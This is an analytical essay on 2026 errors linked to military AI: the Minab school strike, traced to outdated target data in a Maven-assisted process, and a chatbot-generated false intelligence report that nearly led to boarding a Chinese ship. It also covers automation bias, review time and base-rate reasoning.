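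Sources usually give a figure of 1,000 targets for the first day, but they don't all count the same thing. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000. Neither statement means that Maven found all the targets itself. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven "supported" almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which could mean anything from finding the target to showing it on a map.

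By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. That is slightly faster than the Israeli military's pace in the first five weeks of the Gaza war.

### The strike on the school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Parents were on their way to take their children home. One father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he was waiting at the front door when a missile hit the school. Both his sons, aged seven and eight, died. He put his arrival at about 11:20, later than the governor's time for the strike.

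Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths and later 182 (168 children and 14 adults). The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. ProPublica reports that the next day, the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video showing a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a site next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the DIA.

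The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show a wall separating the two since 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The school also had its own website. An analyst who looked at a recent image and asked whether the building was still military would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

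### How the record stayed wrong

One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

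Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) says the school was repeatedly "revalidated" as a target. More reviews add little protection if every reviewer consults the same record, because a target file copied from the database will match it even when the entry is wrong.

CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings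 were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

If these accounts are right, commanders could have prevented the strike without seeing the analyst's note. The alerts could not identify the building as a school, but they did warn commanders to check the data again. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

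### What the software may have done

Maven may have picked out the building on its own, ranked an entry that people had made years earlier, or only displayed that entry. The published evidence fits the second best. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site was not already on a list. The repeated reviews after 2019 support this. But planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

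Its sources disagreed about what the military thought it was hitting. One said the school building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the area and did not know whether the missile had missed it or officials had confused the two buildings.

Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg report that cites officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. The officials listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. "Reliance" could mean that officers trusted Maven's ranking of the site, or only that they could not have attacked so many places without the software.

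If officers accepted the building as a target because Maven recommended it, they showed automation bias. If commanders dismissed a computer's correct warning that the data was old, they made nearly the opposite mistake, and the case is more like that of the USS Vincennes. Both could have happened, since an officer can trust a system's list of targets and ignore its alerts.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. Defense One infers from the strike that Maven lets the military select targets faster than people can validate them. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but people had about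 ten years to correct the school's faulty entry.

### The official response

The Pentagon has not published a finding on the cause. In March it announced an investigation led by an officer from outside CENTCOM, who reportedly submitted a first version of it in April. Cooper told the Senate in May that an American bomb may have destroyed the school. According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, he said it was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, although human rights groups and journalists had documented others. Five days later he said the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Experts had already told The Washington Post that being beside or even inside a military compound does not make a school a lawful target.

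The military also put off part of its usual review. Cohen reports that the first two stages of its damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated US forces had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay since April was due to failures going back years that needed further examination. Cohen's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead together. They also said CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes continued.

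Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the Minab report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since, so the explanation of the strike still comes mostly from anonymous officials, who broadly agree about the outdated data.

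### Reviewing 1,000 targets

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. If the targets were split among fifty teams working around the clock, each team would have 72 minutes per target, long enough to study recent images and search for the building online. Approval is harder to divide up. If a single three-star officer had to approve every target, that officer would still have only 86 seconds for each, however many teams had prepared the files.

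According to the Israeli military, the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" before the war identifying sites and compiling lists. The figures above leave out any review done before the bombing began. A naval base doesn't move, so staff can study it weeks ahead. Fifty teams working eight hours a day for three weeks would have 8,400 hours, or more than eight hours for each of 1,000 targets. The missile hit the school about an hour into the war, so the building was almost certainly on a list beforehand. A shortage of time on 28 February is therefore a poor explanation for the mistake.

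A site reviewed early can change before the attack, so someone has to check it again shortly before the strike. This check takes less time than the original review. If comparing the file with a recent image took ten minutes per target, 50 teams could recheck all 1,000 targets in three hours and 20 minutes, and five teams could do it in about 33 hours.

It is unclear whether anyone did such a check. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. A shortage of staff may be part of the reason. Jack Shanahan, who led Project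 Maven in its early years, said targeting was a neglected career field and he could barely find people for it in 2017, but he still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

Review time becomes a more serious limit later in a war. Once staff have used up the prepared list and software is producing new targets from the latest damage reports, they no longer have weeks to study each one. The 86 seconds and 72 minutes are then closer to the time they have.

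### Changes to Maven after the strike

By September 2026, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

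These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. Software that compared the target list with public maps and websites might well have flagged a school with its own website. The workload would be manageable. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and a team of officers spent half an hour on each, 50 teams would finish in an hour.

But Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so a wrong entry could remain and be used in another plan. A better alert is also not enough if commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly did before the strike on the school. The Pentagon could require a named officer to record what recent evidence they had checked before a flagged target went forward. That would slow some strikes, but the record would show who had decided that the old data was good enough.

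### The report about the Chinese ship

CNN revealed the other error on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence that CNN pieced together from four people familiar with the episode:

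1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft had already taken off.
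5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so there is no official account to compare with the sources'.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that it is also unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot and how officials discovered the error. They may have had a routine procedure for checking such reports, or one person may have happened to ask a good question. The claim about a war is one source's opinion. A boarding that found ordinary cargo would have angered China, but a war would have required further decisions by both governments.

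Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who apparently accepted a wrong answer from a machine, although the wording of the question may have encouraged that answer. It is less apt for the officers who received the report, because they had a document in a familiar format from an analyst in their own military, and it is unclear whether they knew that AI had helped to write it. Officers cannot adjust their trust to the AI's reliability if they do not know it was involved. Shanahan had warned of the same problem in nuclear decisions. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

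### Why one alarming report needs corroboration

Even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons. A method of analysing manifests catches 95 percent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. For 100,000 ships, the results would be:

| | Carrying nuclear parts | Not carrying them | Total |
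|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged ships carry nuclear parts, so a flagged ship has about a 9 percent chance of carrying them. An officer who hears that the method is right 99 percent of the time might easily assume that the chance is 99 percent.

If a second method were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, a ship flagged by both would be guilty about 90 percent of the time. The second method would flag about 90 of the 95 guilty ships and only about ten of the 999 innocent ones. It needs different evidence, such as photographs of the ship being loaded or a source at the port. Asking the same chatbot to rewrite its answer as a formal report adds no evidence, and neither does having five officers read the report and find it convincing, so the probability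 stays at 9 percent.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has published an error rate for the chatbot. The analyst may have had a good reason to look at this ship. If one in 20 ships with similar warning signs carried nuclear parts, a single flag from the same method would mean an 83 percent chance that the ship carried them. Officers who receive a report therefore need to know both why the analyst picked the ship and what the software concluded.

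Officers should not ignore a 9 percent chance either, because it is almost 90 times the chance for an ordinary ship and the cargo would be very dangerous. That chance justifies following the ship while analysts look for other evidence. Sending armed people aboard a Chinese vessel requires much more certainty, and a cargo ship is slow enough that officers usually have time to get it.

### Where each check came

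| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| People who could catch the error | Analysts, reviewers, lawyers and commanders | The analyst and the officials who received the report |
| What they had in front of them | A database entry for a military site, reportedly with alerts that the data was old | A standard intelligence report, with the underlying intelligence available |
| What could reveal the error | A recent image or the 2019 note | The intelligence on which the report was based |
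| When someone acted on it | After the strike | After aircraft had taken off |

More people had a chance to catch the error at Minab than the one about the Chinese ship, and they had years to do it, but the routine checks apparently used no information from outside the database. A lawyer estimating civilian harm would have started from an entry that described a naval building, much as the later legal checks on Lavender's targets assumed that each man was a militant. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials went back to the evidence behind the report.

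They probably did so because the claim was so unusual. Senior officers are likely to question a report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship, while one more building on a list of 1,000 gets very little attention. Boarding the ship also risked a confrontation with a nuclear power, whereas striking another Iranian base was part of the campaign's purpose.

Commanders also had more chances to catch the error with the ship, because an interception takes time and they can call back aircraft and boarding teams at several points. At Minab, officers had no comparable stage at which they were likely to check the evidence again, and those who believed the building was military had no reason to stop the missile.

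The ship is weak evidence that late checks usually work. CNN could report the near miss because somebody had found the error. If the military has acted on other false reports without discovering the mistake, those cases would not appear in an account like CNN's. Cooper's count of one known case of civilian casualties likewise depends on how thoroughly CENTCOM looked for others.

### Similar errors before AI

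Defenders of military AI can point to very similar mistakes that predate it. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because maps and databases still showed the embassy at its old address. In 1993, the US government accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none on board.

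The sources on the 2026 errors support part of this defence. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the evidence. The error about the Chinese ship fits her description well, because a chatbot can word a weak inference as fluently as a strong one.

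Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes a stronger form of the defence, that AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it helps. Looking at Maven's early years, Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the men inside were farm workers driving home. Two of them died, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, people wrongly treated a vehicle that the software had correctly detected as a threat.

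Shabibi's companion investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), examines American strikes in Somalia and reports that civilian harm increased when American forces began using AI. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because commanders may also have changed how often or whom they attacked. A fair test would compare similar strikes planned with and without the software.

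AI can increase the number of errors by increasing the number of decisions, even if it makes no individual decision worse. If one target in 1,000 is a school, clinic or home that the database wrongly lists as military, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a place about once every 20 days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit about one every day, unless it also finds more people to check the targets.
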